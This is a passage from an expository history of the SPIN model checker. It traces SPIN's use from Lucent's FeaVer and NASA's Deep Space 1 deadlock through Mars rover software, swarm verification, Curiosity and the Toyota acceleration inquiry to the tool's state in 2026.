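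Holzmann and Smith built a system called FeaVer around this method. As they describe in *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000), it kept a database of requirements and the latest results, and users could start new checks from a web browser. It showed each violation as a chart of messages or as a trace through the C source. The requirements, all written in LTL, covered about 20 telephone features, including call waiting and conference calling. According to the SPIN project's page, 16 processors ran the checks every night for several months before Lucent put the switch on the market.

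Extraction keeps a model up to date with the code, but the user still decides how much detail to abstract away, as with Holzmann's own extractor, AX, which he describes in *Logic Verification of ANSI-C code with SPIN*. Holzmann warns in his lecture notes that a wrong abstraction can produce false error reports or hide real errors.

The Ames group wrote its own translator, Java PathFinder, which turned programs in a large subset of Java into Promela. The group chose Java partly for its built-in concurrent threads and partly because it doubted that LISP had a future at NASA. The translator took eight months to develop. SPIN could then look for deadlocks in a Java program without further instructions, and programmers could add assertions or LTL formulas.

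### A deadlock in space

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, when it had completed 70 percent of its test objectives, the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The Executive had stopped, although the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. Two of the Executive's processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce.

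Engineers had found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months of testing on simpler simulators, but this one had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL. Using data from the spacecraft, the Remote Agent team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. On Friday the team ran a six-hour scenario that achieved the remaining objectives. The team prepared a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur, and the correction had received too little testing.

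The Ames group had offered to help, and on Friday the Remote Agent team gave it the Executive's source code and challenged it to find the error. The group knew only that the failure involved signals exchanged between a planner process and an Executive process. It decided to finish by Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return from JPL, and to have no contact with the team until then.

The group split in two for this "clean room" experiment. One subgroup read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday it explained the structure of these lines to the other subgroup, without saying what it suspected. By Sunday morning the second subgroup had written a small Java model, which Java PathFinder translated into Promela. SPIN found the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

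The faulty process first checked whether a new event had arrived. If none had, it waited for one. It then sent a signal to a second process. The event could arrive after the check but before the wait, exactly as in the daemon. The first process would then miss the event, keep waiting and never send its signal, while the second process waited for that signal before producing another event.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their 1997 work had not prevented this. They were evaluating SPIN and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole Executive, and programmers wrote the faulty code after that work had ended. By then the Ames team had already reported the pattern and proposed a remedy. The mistake still reappeared in a different part of the same software, so correcting one instance of a concurrency error evidently did little to keep it out of new code.

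The weekend experiment is weaker evidence for automatic checking than the result alone suggests. Members of both subgroups recognised the error pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search before SPIN ran. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, gives the subsystem's size as 10,000 lines of LISP, and nobody tried to search all of it. SPIN did turn a suspicion into a definite sequence of steps that leads to a deadlock. The experiment also supports checking code early, since the pattern that SPIN had exposed before launch proved able to stop a spacecraft's controller.

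The Java model also contained a simplification that nobody had proved safe. The original program counted events without limit, which would have made the state space infinite, so the model counted 0, 1, 2 and then started again at 0. If exactly three events arrived between two checks, the model's counter would show no change, although the program's would. A deadlock that depended on this coincidence would exist only in the model. The reported deadlock was real because it needed only one event at the wrong moment.

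The group later built a tool that made such simplifications more systematically. It replaced the counters with true-or-false variables that recorded, for example, whether the process's count equalled the event's. A separate program for checking logical formulas worked out how each step changed these variables. For instance, if the two counts were equal and one went up, they were no longer equal. If the tool could not determine the result, the model allowed both values and SPIN tried each. This can add false errors to the model but does not remove real ones.

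In 1998 the aerospace company Honeywell asked the group whether model checking could find an error that testing had missed in DEOS, its real-time operating system for aircraft. Honeywell gave no specifics about the error. Using Java and the translator, the group found a subtle error in the way DEOS managed the time allotted to each thread. Honeywell then set up its own model-checking team.

The Ames group eventually stopped translating into Promela, which was a poor fit for Java's objects. It built a second Java PathFinder that searches compiled Java programs directly, without SPIN. According to Lowry, one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002.

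### Checking the spacecraft's C code

Holzmann also worked on Deep Space 1 with Peter Glück of JPL, but on flight software written in C. They began with a known defect in the module that sends data to Earth, to see whether SPIN could reproduce it. The module had over 6,000 lines of code and depended on the spacecraft's hardware and operating system. Glück and Holzmann replaced the hardware and operating system with stand-ins that returned arbitrary responses, such as success or failure, and wrote a 146-line test harness.

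The defect concerned a command to purge stored data. A variable becomes positive when the command arrives and should return to zero once the module has carried it out, so the requirement was `[](v > 0 -> <>(v == 0))`. SPIN found two violations within seconds. In the one already known, the command is lost because it arrives when a message buffer is full. In the other, a continuous stream of higher-priority messages postpones the purge forever. The test harness could generate such a stream, but engineers would have to judge whether it would ever occur on the spacecraft.

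They then checked the module of about 1,900 lines that runs sequences of commands sent from the ground. SPIN found a race condition they had not known about. One thread checks each command and another executes it. After the first thread accepts a command to deactivate a sequence, a command to reactivate it can arrive before the second thread has deactivated it. The first thread rejects the new command because the sequence is still active. The deactivation then takes effect, and the sequence stays off.

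Operators on the ground were unlikely to send two such commands in quick succession, but the spacecraft's automatic fault protection might. It could stop all sequences in response to a serious fault and immediately restart one it needed for recovery. Glück and Holzmann established that the design did not rule out the necessary timing, but not whether it could occur in flight.

For the first module, Glück and Holzmann wrote the main control threads by hand in a few lines of Promela and had them call the original C procedures. They had planned to replace these procedures one by one with extracted models until the known defect appeared, but it appeared before they had replaced any. SPIN could vary the order of the calls but could not interrupt a procedure halfway through, so it could not find races inside the procedures. Glück and Holzmann expected that a more detailed model could reveal further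 errors, but they lacked the resources to pursue them in the first module.

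## SPIN at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from 2003

Holzmann did the Deep Space 1 work while he was still at Bell Labs. Many of his colleagues left around 2001 and 2002, about 20 of them for Google, and he began looking for a new job too. He told NASA Tech Briefs in 2009 that the passion of the people working on space missions had drawn him to JPL.

JPL (2003) announced on 1 May that Holzmann had joined to develop its new Laboratory for Reliable Software. The laboratory would study how to ensure the quality of mission-critical software, from the start of a project to the monitoring of a spacecraft in flight. Holzmann would also advise individual projects. JPL's managers chose him because his methods had already worked on large projects.

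Holzmann described the laboratory as "more or less" an experiment. In 2005 it began a project with NASA Ames, Princeton and other partners to add automatic checks to every stage of software development, starting with a tool that linked written requirements to SPIN. NASA awarded about $15 million over five years, but a reorganisation ended the funding after roughly a year and a half.

### Running C code inside a model

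Holzmann and a colleague at JPL had called the Deep Space 1 spacecraft's C procedures from a few lines of Promela. *Model-Driven Software Verification* (Holzmann and Joshi, 2004) developed this into a general method. The user writes a test harness in Promela that can choose any input at each step and pass it to the C program. SPIN runs the program, checks the result, then backs up and tries a different input.

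When SPIN backs up, it has to restore the C program's variables as well as its own. The user lists the C variables with the keyword `c_track`, and SPIN saves their values after each piece of C code runs. At first SPIN also used all these values to decide whether it had visited a state before. But a real program contains many details that are irrelevant to a requirement, such as the addresses where it stores the entries of a list. SPIN counted two states as different even if they differed only in such details.

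Version 4.1 let users mark a variable `UnMatched`, so that SPIN saves and restores it but ignores it when comparing states. The user can then write a C function that computes a summary of the ignored variables, and SPIN compares the summaries. In a model of noughts and crosses, SPIN visited 5,510 states when it compared whole boards. With a function that gave the same number to all rotations and mirror images of a board, it visited 771.

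A badly chosen summary can hide errors. Suppose x repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2 while y repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2, 3, and both advance together. The requirement is that x + y is always even, and the summary records only whether the sum is even. After one step both variables are 1 and the summary is the same as at the start, so SPIN stops searching. It misses the error two steps later, when x is 0, y is 3 and the sum is odd. To be safe, a summary must treat two states as alike only if both meet the requirement or both violate it, and every step from either state has a counterpart from the other that leads to states that are again alike.

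Holzmann and Joshi tried the method on software from the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Eleven threads on each rover competed for 15 shared resources, such as the drive motors and the antennas, and an arbiter of about 3,000 lines of C controlled access to them. If a request to communicate with Earth arrived while the rover was driving, the arbiter withdrew permission to use the motors, waited for confirmation, and then granted the antennas.

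An exhaustive search with all 11 threads was out of reach, so they checked three users competing for three resources, in three versions:

| Version | States | Seconds | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promela model written by hand | 272,068 | 2.2 | 41.8 |
| Original C code, comparing all relevant data | 11,453,800 | 1,458 | 701.7 |
| Original C code with abstraction | 261,543 | 5.1 | 55.2 |

With abstraction, searching the real code required only slightly more computing resources than searching a model of it, and the harness took only 110 lines of Promela. All three versions produced counterexamples to requirements that the arbiter was already known to violate. Holzmann and Joshi reported no new errors. Each call to the arbiter ran without interruption, so the search could not have found a race inside it.

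### A file system that survives a reset

Spirit landed in January 2004 and stopped communicating 18 Martian days later. It was rebooting repeatedly. Each time it started, its file system claimed memory in proportion to the number of files in flash storage, including deleted ones, and by then it needed more than the rover had. Engineers commanded Spirit to run without its flash file system, recovered what data they could, and reformatted the storage. *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, by Groce, Havelund and colleagues, says that the file system and the flight software each behaved as described, but that nobody had properly understood how they would interact.

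This and other, less public problems convinced JPL's engineers that commercial flash file systems were not ideal for critical missions. The Laboratory for Reliable Software started writing its own in mid-2005 and also proposed the task to other researchers as a challenge. *New Challenges in Model Checking*, by Holzmann, Joshi and Groce, explains why the task is difficult. Flash memory consists of pages grouped into blocks, typically 32 pages to a block. A program should write to a page only once between erasures, and it can erase only whole blocks. A block can endure perhaps 100,000 erasures, so the file system has to keep moving data to spread the wear. Power may fail at any moment, and afterwards almost every operation must appear either finished or never started.

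They planned to place the file system between two Promela models. One represents a user who issues commands, and the other represents hardware that sometimes fails. One of their sample requirements is that no page is written twice without an erasure in between:

`[](pw -> X(!pw U be))`

Here `pw` means a write to a given page, `be` means an erasure of its block, and `X` means "in the next state". Because of the `U`, the formula holds only if the block of every written page is eventually erased, a condition that is not in the verbal requirement.

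SPIN could search the prototype exhaustively when the user model only read and wrote a single file, but it could not do so for the full file system. Groce and colleagues ran searches for a week on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory and found that even a tiny configuration had at least trillions of states, after abstractions that could hide errors. About three months of formal proof work with the theorem prover ACL2 produced more than 230 theorems, but established only the partial correctness of the design's function for creating a directory.

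They therefore used SPIN as a very systematic tester. The harness picked an operation, ran it on both the flash file system and a second, independent file system, and compared the results. It could also simulate a sudden reset in the middle of an operation. An earlier, simpler program had picked operations at random and done surprisingly well. When they switched to SPIN to test a low-level storage module, it found only one interesting error that random testing had missed.

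SPIN covered more than random testing in longer runs: after three hours, it had reached all the known reachable arrangements of page types in the flash memory, while random testing had reached at most 65 percent. Random testing and SPIN exposed hundreds of errors, and the team eventually used SPIN for all its file system testing on the Curiosity rover. Both methods missed an arithmetic overflow in the read and write operations because the testers had limited the inputs to sizes that seemed reasonable. Splat, a tool that calculates inputs to make a program follow each of its paths, found the overflow.

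### Many small searches

Memory was the main limit on SPIN in the 1990s, but ten years later the main limit was time. A bit-state search that covers 100 million states an hour, at half a byte each, fills 50 megabytes an hour and would take almost two months to fill 64 gigabytes. Processors had also stopped getting much faster, and manufacturers were putting more cores on each chip instead.

In *Swarm Verification Techniques*, Holzmann, Joshi and Groce proposed replacing one long search with many short ones that run in parallel. Each search uses little memory and covers only part of the state space. The searches use different hash functions and try the available steps in different orders, so they tend to cover different parts.

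The test model generates all 32-bit numbers, over four billion, and a hundred randomly chosen numbers stand for errors. An exhaustive search would need more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A single bit-state search with 32 megabytes found 4 of the hundred. Four searches with different hash functions found 9 between them, and 16 searches that also varied the number of hash functions found 24. Randomising the order of steps worked far better, and 81 such searches found all hundred.

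On a model of DEOS, the Honeywell operating system, the best single search with 512 kilobytes of memory reached 4.3 percent of the 22 million states. A hundred different searches of that size together reached about 41 percent. They also used a hundred times as much computing, but anyone with a hundred processors can run them in parallel and save waiting time.

The most striking result came from a model of an experimental network design with more than 10¹¹ states and a known error reachable in about 350 steps. A single bit-state search with 32 gigabytes of memory ran for 34 days without finding the error. Swarms of a hundred searches, each using at most 32 megabytes, found it easily. However, when a swarm finds no errors, an unknown number of states remain unvisited.

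### Curiosity

Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012, carrying more code than all previous Mars missions combined. One of two computers in the rover's body controlled the whole mission, running 120 parallel tasks. Race conditions had caused significant trouble on earlier missions and were always possible with so many tasks.

The flight software team used SPIN on several critical components, including the flash file system, the data-management subsystem, and the algorithm that decides which of the two computers takes control when the spacecraft starts up. If both computers took control, or neither did, nobody would be there to fix the problem by hand.

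For critical algorithms with several threads, the team extracted models directly from the C code with Modex, a descendant of the extractor Holzmann built for the PathStar telephone switch. For larger subsystems, it went back to writing models by hand. The largest was data management, with about 45,000 lines of C. The team worked closely with the module's designer to reduce it to a Promela model of about 1,600 lines. Such a reduction is possible because most of the code has nothing to do with how tasks interact, but it requires someone who can identify the code that does.

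In most cases the checks found subtle concurrency errors, which the programmers could correct before launch. For the file system, the team reran the checks after every code change, and Holzmann was often surprised at how easily they caught new mistakes. This avoided the problem he had described in 2002, that programmers could dismiss SPIN's reports because the code had changed since someone modelled it.

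SPIN was one of several precautions. All flight code had to follow up to 31 rules, chosen because breaking them had contributed to past failures. Every night, four static analysers checked the code for suspicious patterns without running it. In 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012, engineers worked through about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from tools, and changed the code in response to 84 percent of them.

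There are no comparable figures for SPIN. Holzmann did not say how many errors it found or how they would have affected the mission. NASA's rules prevented him from publishing the flight code, so outsiders cannot repeat the checks or judge whether the models accurately represented the code.

### The queue example

Holzmann demonstrated the procedure on a published algorithm for a double-ended queue rather than on flight code. Several threads can add and remove items at either end without locking the queue. They rely on an instruction called DCAS, which, in one indivisible step, checks that two memory locations still contain the expected values and, if both do, writes new values to both. A thread reads the queue's pointers, prepares its change and attempts the DCAS. If another thread has changed the pointers in the meantime, the DCAS fails and the first thread starts again.

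David Detlefs and colleagues published the algorithm in 2000 with a four-page summary of a proof. A few years later Simon Doherty, a master's student, tried to formalise the proof with a theorem prover and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. A corrected version could be proved, but each of the two proof attempts reportedly took several months. Leslie Lamport then showed that a model checker could find the flaws in less than two days, most of which went into writing the model.

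Holzmann wrote a small test in C. A writer adds the numbers 0 to 9 at the right end of the queue, and a reader removes numbers from the right end and asserts that they arrive in order. A nine-line file told Modex which functions to extract. A single command then produced the model, compiled it and searched it in 12 seconds, of which the search itself took 0.02. SPIN reported that the assertion could fail, and Holzmann explained the counterexample like this:

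1. The writer begins to add 0. It creates an entry and reads the queue's pointers, but pauses just before the DCAS that would attach the entry.
2. The reader removes an item and gets 0, although the writer has not attached it yet.
3. The reader tries again, now expecting 1, and gets 0 a second time. The assertion fails.

The example is weak for two reasons. Both threads work at the right end, where the last item added is the first to come out, so if the writer adds 0 and 1 before the reader starts, even a correct queue returns 1 first and the assertion fails. The counterexample also doesn't follow from the published code. The writer in step 1 has just found the queue empty, and nothing has changed it since. The reader's routine makes the same test, so it should also report that the queue is empty.

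Doherty's work established that the algorithm is flawed, but a failure of this assertion does not show it. The 12 seconds show how quickly a programmer can now get from C code to a search. The requirement still has to be right, and no extractor checks that. The months of theorem proving also produced a proof of the corrected algorithm, a more general result than a clean SPIN run, which would have covered only two threads and ten numbers.

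### The Toyota inquiry

In 2010 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to help find out why some Toyota cars had reportedly accelerated without the driver intending it. The software team, from JPL and Ames, had about four months. It focused on the engine control software of the 2005 Camry and worked in offices controlled by Toyota, because the source code could not leave them.

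According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the ideal would have been a model of the complete throttle control system. SPIN could then have checked a requirement such as "the throttle is never wide open unless the pedal is fully pressed". This check would have required a realistic model of everything that feeds signals to the software. Toyota had none, and the team had no time to build one.

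Instead, the team made six smaller models of the parts that seemed most likely to matter. Three passed, including the model of the method that keeps tasks from interrupting one another while they use shared data. Two, covering sensor input and the signal that drives the throttle motor, showed potential problems. The sixth, covering how the software learns the accelerator pedal's position, was inconclusive. NASA judged that the potential problems required unrealistic delays and could not be tied to unintended acceleration.

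When the results came out in February 2011, Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA study, said it had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations" (Tech Briefs, *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*). Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely hard for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

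Michael Barr later examined the software as an expert witness in an Oklahoma court case. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he wrote that his team had found what NASA had looked for, a malfunction that opens the throttle without any action by the driver and that no fail-safe reliably detects. He also pointed out that NASA had never ruled software out as a cause. His 800-page report was not available outside the court system. SPIN's part in the inquiry is less open to dispute, because six partial models, one of them inconclusive, could not have shown that the whole system was free of such faults.

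### SPIN in 2026

Holzmann received the 2015 Harlan D. Mills Award for his model checking tools and coding standards, and for getting them used in mission-critical software, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Gerard J. Holzmann*. SPIN has been under a standard open-source licence since January 2016. Its latest numbered versions, 6.5.1 and 6.5.2, date from 2019 and 2020.

Research around SPIN continues. *Second CfP* (Hartmanns, 2026) invited papers for the 32nd SPIN symposium, held in Turin in April 2026. *Applications and Limitations of the SPIN model checker* (Radziwiłowicz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, where Holzmann had studied, compared SPIN with two other checkers. The public source repository, nimble-code's *Spin*, includes swarm search among the standard options and refers users to Modex for checking C code directly. According to the repository, most people still use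 SPIN by writing a model in Promela themselves.
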